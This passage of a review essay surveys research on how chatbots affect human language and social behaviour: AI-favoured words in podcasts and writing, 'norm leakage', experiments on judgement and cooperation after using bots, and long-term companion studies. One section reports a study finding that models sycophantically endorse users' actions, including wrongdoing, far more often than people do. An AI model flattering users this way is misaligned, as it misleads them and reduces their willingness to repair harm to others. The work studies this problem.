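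Anderson and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing each podcast with itself. But guests and episode lengths change. In their collection, Lex Fridman's podcast grew from 2.25 million to 3.61 million words, or from about a fifth of the total to nearly a third, so some of the apparent change could reflect how Fridman and his guests talk. Following the same people over time would be a better test.

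AI-written notes are a more serious difficulty for studies of prepared talks, because a speaker who reads ChatGPT's words aloud hasn't necessarily learned them. Yakura and colleagues also analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, and found rises in "delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous". *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences with over 30,000 conference paper abstracts. A group of eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant", "crucial" and "enhance", became more common in both, but the increase was smaller in the talks.

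The rise would be smaller in speech if authors used ChatGPT for their abstracts and picked up only some of its words themselves. But speakers may also have used it to prepare their talks or slides, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. AI-written text is common in other settings where people make speeches. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 over 15 per cent of motions in the UK parliament contained at least one AI-generated paragraph.

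Podcasts are better, but filtering for spontaneous speech doesn't remove all scripted text. Yakura and colleagues judged whether each episode was spontaneous from a section in the middle, but their word counts appear to cover the whole transcript. A host might read out an introduction written by ChatGPT ("today we delve into the science of sleep") and then have an unscripted conversation. Because they counted whether a word appeared anywhere in an episode, that one sentence would be enough for the episode to count as using "delve". Anderson and colleagues likewise couldn't remove every advertisement or prepared question. A useful check would be to count only guests' words, and only in the middle of each episode.

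The estimate for "delve" would also be wrong if ChatGPT changed how often people say the control words. It would be too low if ChatGPT made people say "arc" and "dose" more often, and too high if it made people say them less. Yakura and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. They still found a rise in "delve" with three other ways of choosing or weighting the controls, although the evidence was weaker, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.09. The highest p-value came from a version with only ten control words, where no lower value was possible. Words that ChatGPT avoids showed no general fall, which also makes it less likely that a fall in the control words created the effect.

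Even if ChatGPT caused the rise, speakers could have picked up "delve" from AI-edited abstracts or from colleagues instead of from a chatbot. The podcast data don't record who used a chatbot, so they can't separate these routes. Anderson and colleagues suggest following speakers over time and recording their use of AI and their exposure to its writing.

ChatGPT remains the most likely cause of the rise of its characteristic words in science and technology podcasts, because any other cause would have to increase the use of those same words and take effect soon after its release. The size of the effect on people's own speech is much less certain. Scripted introductions could account for part of the 44 per cent, and nobody has yet measured how much.

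### Less variety in written style

The use of AI-associated words in writing has changed in many languages besides English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news articles from 2020–21 and 2023–24. AI-associated words became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while matched comparison words became 4.5 per cent less common. The use of AI-associated words rose by 71 per cent in German and 89 per cent in Romanian, but fell in 8 of the 34 languages.

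These words make up a tiny part of the vocabulary. In scientific papers, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* puts the number of affected words at slightly over a thousand, out of tens of millions of distinct words. But writing can become more uniform even if most words are as common as before.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of change in more than 880,000 texts. Their study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. To follow public writing over time, they used 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv.

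They scored each text on five measures of complexity, four for the variety of its vocabulary and one for the distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance of each measure across each month's texts and averaged the results. A lower variance means the texts were more alike in complexity, but it doesn't show that they were simpler, or more alike in tone or humour.

After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. In the arXiv abstracts, it had already been falling and then fell nearly three times as fast. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, also describes a sharp drop when ChatGPT was introduced, but only the Patch articles showed one.

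The researchers used a program to estimate the share of texts each month that were AI-written, and tested whether changes in this share predicted later changes in variance. The share predicted variance for Reddit and arXiv but not for Patch, so the evidence linking a drop in variance to AI is weakest for the only collection where the drop was sharp. The Reddit result is weaker than it may seem, because the model used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data, so it could easily fit random variation.

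An experiment by Sourati and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts, all written by humans before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". Most combinations of model, instruction and collection reduced the texts' variance, and the statistically significant reductions ranged from 21 to 50 per cent. In one of the exceptions, the variance of the arXiv abstracts rose when Llama 3 corrected their grammar, though not significantly.

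The rewriting largely preserved meaning. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, 87 per cent of the scores were above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of texts and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3 for similarity. This finding applies only to the rewritten texts. The public collections have no original versions to compare, so they can't show whether people were expressing the same ideas in a more uniform way.

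Rewriting also made it harder to infer a writer's traits from a text. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as a writer's age group, gender, political party and personality from original texts, then applied them to rewritten ones. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on average. Their errors skewed toward classifying writers as older, male or Democrats. If people routinely let a model polish their messages, readers may lose some of the clues they use to form an impression of the writer.

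These results could occur even if people haven't changed how they write on their own. The monthly collections mixed unaided writing with texts that AI had written or edited, and the experiment shows that AI rewriting alone can reduce variety. Sourati and colleagues suggest that people might also come to imitate AI-influenced writing without using a model themselves, but their data don't isolate that effect. Researchers could look for it by applying the same measures of complexity to the unscripted parts of podcasts.

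## Experiments on how people judge and treat others after using AI

Norm transfer would matter more in daily life than the spread of words like "delve", because it would affect how patient, courteous and fair people are with each other. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the "norm leakage" hypothesis that habits people practise on a compliant machine carry over into how they speak to and judge other people.

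The proposed process starts when a user finds that an assistant answers a bare command as quickly and helpfully as a polite request. Courtesy then seems like wasted effort, so the user drops it, still gets good answers, and gradually makes a habit of being curt. Because talking to an assistant resembles talking to a person, the habit is more likely to carry over to conversations with people. Gu and colleagues also draw on two ideas from research on behavioural spillover, that people like to be consistent and that they partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Someone who gives orders all day may therefore come to see giving orders as normal.

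Users' expectations of other people could change along with their manners. They may get used to a highly capable partner that rarely objects or expresses its own views, and then find it frustrating when a colleague does.

Gu and colleagues caution that most of the evidence comes from short experiments, and that nobody knows how large the effects are in ordinary life or how long they last. They add that a curt style may stay confined to some settings and never reach close relationships or high-stakes situations. Some people may instead practise patience with an assistant. Messaging apps also encourage short, direct messages, so a general decline in courtesy wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

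The main experiments they cite also test something narrower than the hypothesis. In each one, people dealt with a machine once, usually for a few minutes, and then made a judgement or choice about someone else. This can show an immediate after-effect, but not that people have formed a habit.

### Judging a stranger's work

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,261 people. Each person spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a caption for a funny photo, and the best captions could win a $25 bonus. Some people believed their partner was an AI, and others believed it was another participant called Alex. Both partners were GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that Alex would write more like a person.

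Participants then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!" [sic], from 1 to 10. It was supposedly written by another participant, "Taylor". In the first experiment, people who thought they had worked with an AI rated the caption lower (d = 0.24). In the second, they rated it lower both when Taylor would see the rating (d = 0.24) and when only the researchers would (d = 0.21).

Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. A *d* of 0.24 means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the person from the AI group would have given the lower rating about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups didn't differ. The effect is small, but it also appeared in the private ratings, which suggests that people's judgement had changed and they weren't just being less tactful towards Taylor.

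Tey and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Another 946 people found the two groups' captions equally funny, so the AI group had not raised its standards after seeing better captions. Both groups were also about equally confident that Taylor was human, so the result was not due to the AI group suspecting that Taylor was a bot.

An analysis of the conversations found that people were more demanding with the supposed AI, treated it more as a means to an end, and expressed less positive feeling. Tey and colleagues conclude that this demanding attitude spilled over into the ratings. However, they randomly assigned people's beliefs about the partner, not their behaviour towards it, so the experiments can't show that the demanding behaviour caused the lower ratings.

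The two groups did not differ reliably in how polite they were to the AI, yet one group judged a stranger more harshly. The norm leakage hypothesis has difficulty explaining this result. The harsher judgments probably did not come from a habit of leaving out "please".

Tey and colleagues also found that the effect was no stronger or weaker in people with more experience of conversational AI. This is little evidence about long-term habits, because they excluded anyone who had used AI only once or twice, and because a lasting habit would make heavy users harsher whichever partner they had just worked with.

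The experiment also had no group that wrote captions alone, so we can't tell whether the AI made people harsher or Alex made them kinder. The second possibility is realistic, since Rick van Baaren and colleagues found that people who have just been mimicked by another person are more generous, even to third parties. If Alex made people kinder, the concern would be that AI replaces friendly contact with people, and teaching users to be polite to their assistants might not help.

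### Cooperation after playing with a bot

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which 4,171 people made 83,411 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with choices that affected their pay. In this game, two players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect (refuse to cooperate), but each can earn even more by defecting while the other cooperates.

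Participants first played ten rounds with a partner they believed was either a bot or a person. The partner was actually a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played "tit for tat" (cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous choice). Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

People who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the real person. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of the other group in the first experiment and 0.74 times in the second. At these ratios, someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 per cent of the time would cooperate about 42 and 53 per cent of the time, respectively.

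The second estimate is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, people who had played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner wasn't real. The researchers had also paired people who had played the same first game, so two discouraged players could discourage each other further. In the second experiment, they paired people regardless of their first game, and the groups were about equally suspicious.

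The first partner's behaviour also affected the next game. The table shows how it changed the odds of cooperating at the start of that game, compared with a first partner that had chosen at random.

| First partner's behaviour | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 3.11 times | 1.93 times |
| Always cooperated | 1.86 times | 1.60 times |
| Always defected | No clear difference at first, then a decline | No clear difference at first, then a decline |

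These effects were about as strong after a supposed bot as after a supposed person. In the second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative partner disappeared within about five rounds, while the harm from a defecting partner appeared gradually and lasted until the end of the game.

The study that Gu and colleagues cite for the harm done by defecting bots is equally good evidence that a well-behaved bot can improve how people treat each other, at least briefly. In the second experiment, people who had just played with a tit-for-tat bot began the next game more cooperatively than people who had just played with a supposed person who chose at random. Multiplying the experiment's ratios (0.74 × 1.93) gives a ratio of about 1.4 between the two groups.

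The experiments also provide a limited test of whether compliant machines make people behave worse. Participants defected more against a bot that always cooperated than against a supposed person who behaved identically. But in the next game, there was no sign that playing with this bot had reduced cooperation more than playing with any other bot, and people who had played with it cooperated more than those whose bot had chosen at random.

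However, Harrell and Traeger adjusted these results for how much each participant had cooperated in the first game. If people learned to be selfish by exploiting a bot, some of that effect would come through their choices in that game, and the adjustment would hide that part. A direct test of norm leakage would also need to report the unadjusted results.

Harrell and Traeger suggest that lower empathy explains part of the effect of the bot label. In the second experiment, when people expected a bot, they reported less concern for their partner and less effort to see the partner's point of view. Adjusting for these ratings moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. Another possibility is that people find a bot predictable and become more cautious when they switch to a human.

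The bot was only a program with a picture of a robot, and it couldn't talk. Harrell and Traeger expect that systems such as ChatGPT might have different effects, because communication usually makes people more cooperative.

### Punishing unfairness

Cooperation also depends on people's willingness to act against those who treat others unfairly. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) tested whether unfair treatment by an AI makes people less willing to do this. In four experiments, 2,425 people received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a person. In a second game, they could give up some of their reward to punish a different person who had behaved selfishly.

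| Experiment | Participants | Punished after unfair AI | Punished after unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with real consequences in the second game | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

Far more people chose to punish in the later experiments, possibly because punishing the selfish player in those experiments also rewarded a fair one. The gap between the AI and human groups was 7 to 13 percentage points in every experiment. This included the third, where the first game involved time and the second involved money, so the gap did not depend on the two situations being alike.

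Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to people blaming the AI less than they blamed a person for the same unfair decision, which left them with less desire to punish injustice afterwards. Longoni (2025), one of the researchers, argues in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* that societies need outrage at unfair treatment because it leads people to recognise wrongdoing and uphold norms.

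The same results could mean that an unfair person made participants angrier than usual, while an unfair AI had little effect on them. Harrell and Traeger point out that nobody in these experiments dealt with a neutral or generous AI. A comparison group that received a fair share, or played only the second game, would show whether the unfair AI had made people more indifferent than usual.

This process also differs from norm leakage, because the participants were subject to a decision and had no chance to practise curtness or selfishness on a machine. The findings are more relevant to software that screens job applications or assigns shifts than to a chatbot that helps write an email.

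### Machines that seem more human

In the experiments on captions and cooperation, people seemed to treat others worse after dealing with something they regarded as less than a person. Kim and McGill (2024) propose in *AI-induced dehumanization* that people can also treat others worse after seeing a machine as more like a person.

Their explanation is based on research into how examples affect people's view of a category. After thinking about a politician involved in a scandal, people tend to trust politicians in general a little less, because the example becomes part of their picture of politicians. Psychologists call this assimilation. Kim and McGill argue that a machine that seems to have feelings can likewise become part of someone's picture of people. Because the machine still seems to have less of a mind than a real person, including it makes people in general seem slightly less human.

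In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or running an obstacle course. The dancing robot seemed to have more of a mind. Participants then considered three proposals for workers: meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, dormitories made of tiny capsules, and wristbands that track every movement. Support was low in both groups, but it averaged 3.04 on a 7-point scale among people who had seen the robot dance, compared with 2.64 among the others (d = 0.38).

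A second experiment, with 451 people, tested the explanation by making some robots obviously unlike humans. When the robot had ordinary abilities, people who saw it dance rated humans in general as less human than people who saw it on the obstacle course did. When a description added X-ray, infrared and thermal vision, the result reversed. Kim and McGill expected this because an extreme example is more likely to serve as a contrast. The reversal also makes it less likely that people looked down on humans simply because the machine outperformed them. If they had, the robot with superhuman vision should have had the worst effect.

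In a third experiment, 651 people read about one of three AI services. Compared with reading about a simple survey tool, reading about a virtual therapist that responded to emotions lowered ratings of people's humanness, but reading about a skilled medical diagnosis program had no detectable effect. If this result holds more widely, AI might have this effect when it seems to understand feelings, but not when it is only skilled at a task.

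In the fourth experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI as either very good or poor at understanding emotions. They then placed AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human).

| Rating or choice | Emotionally capable AI | Emotionally limited AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's position on the scale | 40.9 | 26.6 |
| Average person's position | 77.8 | 83.4 |
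| Chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one | 65% | 52% |

All participants read about harsh working conditions at Amazon's warehouses before choosing a gift card. A higher share chose Amazon after also reading an enthusiastic article about AI, which Kim and McGill interpret as a sign that they cared less about the workers. But the article may also have made a technology company more attractive. Offering a choice between two companies without AI products would rule this out.

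Some evidence supports this. In a supplementary experiment in the *Methodological Details Appendix*, people gave less to charity after seeing AI agents that looked more human, but a humanlike appearance made no difference when the agents were not AI. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who tended to see objects as humanlike also tended to see other people as less human. This is a correlation, so both tendencies could have a common cause.

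Participants in the experiments described above gave opinions about imaginary workers, rated people in general or chose a gift card. A summary by the London School of Economics, where Kim works, nevertheless describes the effect as "mistreatment of real persons in workplaces" (LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*). Participants also watched or read about machines instead of talking to them, so the effects of a long conversation with a warm chatbot could be larger, smaller or absent.

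### An experiment to separate the explanations

If people become harsher because they feel little empathy for a machine, making the assistant more humanlike should help, but according to Kim and McGill, it should make things worse.

Both papers could be right, because they made different comparisons. Tey and colleagues compared a supposed person with an AI, while Kim and McGill compared machines that seemed more or less humanlike. The after-effects might be worst with a machine that seems humanlike enough to change how people see each other, but not enough for people to treat it well. Kim and McGill's explanation could also account for the caption experiments, if talking to a fluent AI made people in general seem less human.

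To separate the explanations, researchers could give everyone the same task and model, and randomly vary two things: whether the assistant seems to have feelings, and whether it acts on bare commands or helps only when users ask politely and explain what they need. Participants would then judge a real stranger's work and decide whether to give up money to help that person.

| Explanation | If the assistant seems more humanlike | If users have to be courteous to it |
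|---|---|---|
| Users practise curt habits | Little change if they address it the same way | Kinder to the stranger |
| Users feel little empathy for a machine | Kinder to the stranger | Little change unless courtesy increases empathy |
| Users come to see people as more like machines | Harsher to the stranger | Little change |

The experiment would also need a group that believed it was working with a person, and a group that worked alone to show whether the assistant had made people harsher. Participants should separately rate their empathy for the assistant, how much of a mind it seemed to have, and how human they considered people in general, because a humanlike assistant could affect several of these at once.

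An experiment would need about 270 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the caption experiments. It would need considerably more people to test whether courtesy has a different effect with a humanlike assistant than with a machinelike one.

### Keeping machines and people apart

Norm leakage requires people to carry a habit into a setting where it doesn't belong, and even young children are good at avoiding this. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 22 children aged five to ten talked to an animated agent that a researcher secretly operated on a tablet. The agent told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. All the children learned to use the word.

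The children then talked to a second agent, a parent, and a researcher they hadn't met. Each slowed down at some point without mentioning the word. Parents tried it again at home, ideally within a day.

| Conversation partner | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second agent | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

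The children said "bungo" to the agents matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully or affectionately. One boy said it to his mother, grinned, and began speaking slowly himself. She said "bungo", and he replied with the agent's stock line thanking her for the reminder. Several parents described the word as a private joke. Some children objected to the slow speech, and one asked, "Why are you acting like part of the robots?"

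When the researcher asked a painfully slow question, most children waited for it to end and then answered. Some glanced at a parent or tried not to laugh, so they had evidently noticed the slowness. They had just spent much of an hour with partners that sped up on command, yet they still showed a stranger ordinary patience. If norm leakage is correct, people should start to lose this kind of patience.

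The order of the conversations may explain part of the difference, because the researcher always came last. The researcher also held a more formal interview and slowed down for only three questions. The parents were imitating the agent's odd behaviour, which probably encouraged the joke. Hiniker and colleagues note that the study was small, lasted one session and used a contrived word.

"Bungo" is also easy to notice, and someone who notices a habit can decide when to use it. People are less likely to notice that they have rated a caption half a point lower than they would have the day before. The children's good manners are therefore strong evidence that learning a command from a machine doesn't automatically lead people to use it on everyone, but weaker evidence against small changes in how people judge others.

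Other evidence suggests that machines can improve how people treat each other. Hiniker and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic children spoke and interacted more with other people after time with a social robot than after a comparison activity. In another, autistic people who practised social skills with a conversational agent became more skilful in their interactions than those who did not. Designers built these systems to teach social behaviour, so an ordinary assistant might not have the same effect. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether assistants that consistently model patience or politeness could offset norm leakage.

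Tey and colleagues, Harrell and Traeger, and Zhang and colleagues each found their main negative effect in more than one experiment, although each team ran its own repetitions. The results support short-lived effects on judgement and cooperation, but they do not directly show that people become ruder. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* also concludes that it is unclear how people's behaviour towards assistants affects the way they treat each other.

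### Sycophantic advice about a real conflict

A chatbot's advice can also affect how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic answers affect people who ask about their own behaviour. They first measured how often eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

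On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action in 39 per cent of cases. The models did so in about 87 per cent on average, more than twice as often. The average gap was 48 percentage points, and individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder. Cheng and colleagues' overall figure of "49% more often", across all their collections of requests, also appears to be a gap in percentage points.

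They then used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in 6,560 statements describing acts such as deceiving someone or forging a signature. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

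The human replies to the general requests came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be franker than advice from friends. Newer models have also replaced some of those tested, so the figures may not describe current assistants.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of this advice. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had modified the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did.

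Participants rated, on 7-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how sycophantic replies affected these ratings, with the approximate percentage change in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral replies | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
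| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat is the most realistic test, and its effects were the smallest. The effect on repair could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.75 of a point. People know far more about their own disputes than about one they have just read about, so a chatbot may be less able to change their minds.

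These figures compare a sycophantic adviser with one that was more willing to disagree, so some of the difference may come from the second adviser persuading people to apologise. A group that thought about the conflict without any advice would show how much each adviser contributed. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, and people who intend to apologise don't always do so.

In an exploratory analysis for the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If someone complains about a flatmate and the chatbot discusses only the complainer's feelings, the complainer may come away with no new reason to apologise. This would explain why a friendly tone made no difference in the first experiment, since a reply can take the user's side or raise the other person's whether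 it is warm or cold.

This effect differs from the carry-over of curt manners because it depends on what the chatbot tells the user, not on how the user addresses it. Someone who says "please" in every message could still get bad advice about a quarrel. The change also concerns the conflict they discussed, while carry-over would affect how they treat people unconnected to the conversation.

The effect of labeling a partner or reply as AI also differed between the studies. Tey and colleagues found that merely believing a partner was an AI changed how people later judged a stranger. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a sycophantic reply had about the same effect whether people thought it came from an AI or a person. A flattering friend could do the same harm, but the models flattered much more often than the people they were compared with, and they are available at any hour.

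Gu and colleagues nevertheless see sycophancy as a multiplier for norm leakage, because it could strengthen users' expectation that a capable partner won't object. To test this, researchers could have participants discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a more candid chatbot, then record how participants respond when a person criticises them about something unrelated.

Participants trusted the sycophantic models more, rated their replies as better and were more willing to use them again. People who can choose their adviser are therefore likely to use such models repeatedly.

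## Studies of users over weeks and months

An after-effect that lasts ten minutes could still matter if it followed every conversation with an assistant. The effect could grow with each conversation or shrink as people got used to the assistant. A single-session study can't show which happens, so several teams have followed users for three weeks to a year. They mostly measured how much contact people had with others, how lonely they felt and how attached they became to a chatbot. These outcomes are only indirect evidence about norm transfer, because someone can see friends less often and treat them just as well.

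### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the largest of these studies, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text chat, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to choose their own topics, discuss a daily personal prompt (such as what they were grateful for), or discuss a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events had shaped technology).

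Participants rated their contact with family and friends from 0 to 5 and their emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The dependence score was based on how distressed they felt without the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. After the first week, the average dependence score was only 1.45.

By the end of the month, people were socialising slightly less than at the start (an estimated change of −0.02) and were slightly less lonely. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the study, after adjustment for their earlier scores.

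These results don't show that ChatGPT reduced anyone's contact with other people. Every participant used it, so the overall decline could reflect the time of year. If the study began during a holiday period, people would have seen less of their families by the end even without a chatbot.

The result for heavy users has a different weakness, which is that Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let people decide how long to talk beyond the minimum. Average daily use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have socialised less and used ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for how sociable people were at the start doesn't account for this, because the friend left later.

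The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, but they showed no clear effect on socialising. The engaging voice came closest, with its users socialising slightly more than text users (p = 0.09). Users of either voice were less emotionally dependent than text users, which is surprising if a more humanlike chatbot creates stronger attachment. These comparisons may be distorted because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which the type of chatbot had itself affected (users averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text).

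Researchers would have to randomly assign people to long daily conversations, short ones or none to find out whether heavy use reduces socialising. Gu and colleagues treat the four-week study as indirect evidence that the effects of AI on behaviour may accumulate, but acknowledge that it cannot establish cause because it had no group without AI.

### Companions and contact with other people

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", a set of ratings that covers satisfaction with friends, relatives and partners. The groups also gave similar answers when asked whether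 their daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships.

The one sign of benefit was that, on days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported more desire for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game group (about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a 5-point scale). One might expect this desire to fall if a chatbot replaced the company of other people. But the question didn't specify human company, and the difference had disappeared by day 21.

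With about 78 people in each group, the experiment would more often than not miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on how harshly people judged a stranger's caption was smaller than that, so the experiment could easily have missed a similar change in how the Replika users treated their friends. Most participants also weren't particularly attached to Replika. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it at all, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. People who choose to use a companion chatbot may respond differently.

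Guingrich and Graziano describe a more encouraging five-week experiment, in which Chandra and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations, including about struggles in their close relationships. Another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The chatbot group said they liked spending time with other people, and this preference grew over the five weeks. Talking through a problem with a chatbot could help someone raise it with the person concerned, but participants saying they liked company doesn't show that they had those conversations or handled them better.

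A larger experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the chatbot's warmth makes a difference. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in a relationship with the user, and assigned the versions at random.

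People who had one of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, both by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their social health, a measure combining loneliness with contact and support from friends and family, did not detectably differ from that of people with the colder versions. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warmer versions (95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.10). A warm manner therefore seems unlikely to have done much harm to people's social lives within a month. Everyone in the comparison talked to an AI, so the results don't show what would have happened without one.

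The experiment also shows that effects can grow or fade with repetition. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, most of all in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

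In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had one conversation with the AI, and its warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later. This could mean the wish builds through repeated conversations. But the people who talked to the AI for a month answered the question soon after their last session, so their answers may partly reflect how recently they had used it.

At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. This conflicts with the idea that people lose their manners as they get used to a machine, but it is only suggestive because Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random. People may also behave differently towards an AI they have talked to about their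 feelings than towards one they use for tasks such as correcting spreadsheets.

### A year of companion use

Longer studies have followed people who were already using chatbots by choice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensely at the second survey spent less time with others in person. The link was weak. Someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average spent, on average, about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people than the average user did.

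Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. However, they measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. People who already spent little time with others may have been more drawn to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. At the start, those who returned had been lonelier or less satisfied with life than those who didn't, and had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for differences they didn't measure.

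Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, were better able to study which change came first because they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. But chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, while people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. At least some of the link between heavy use and a more limited social life may therefore come from isolated people turning to AI.

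These studies leave out much of what norm transfer would involve. For example, a person could spend ten hours a week with friends and still be less patient with them than a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a companion's constant availability might make the give and take of human relationships seem like hard work, but they did not measure what users expected of friends or partners. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from language models daily for five days, and found that personalising the model changed attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. They say the effects on users' relationships with other people are largely unexamined.

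In a direct test, researchers would ask participants at the start and end of the study how soon a friend should answer a message, or whether a partner who disagrees is being unsupportive. They should also ask participants' friends and partners how recent disagreements went, because a person who has become more demanding may think everyone else has become more difficult.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

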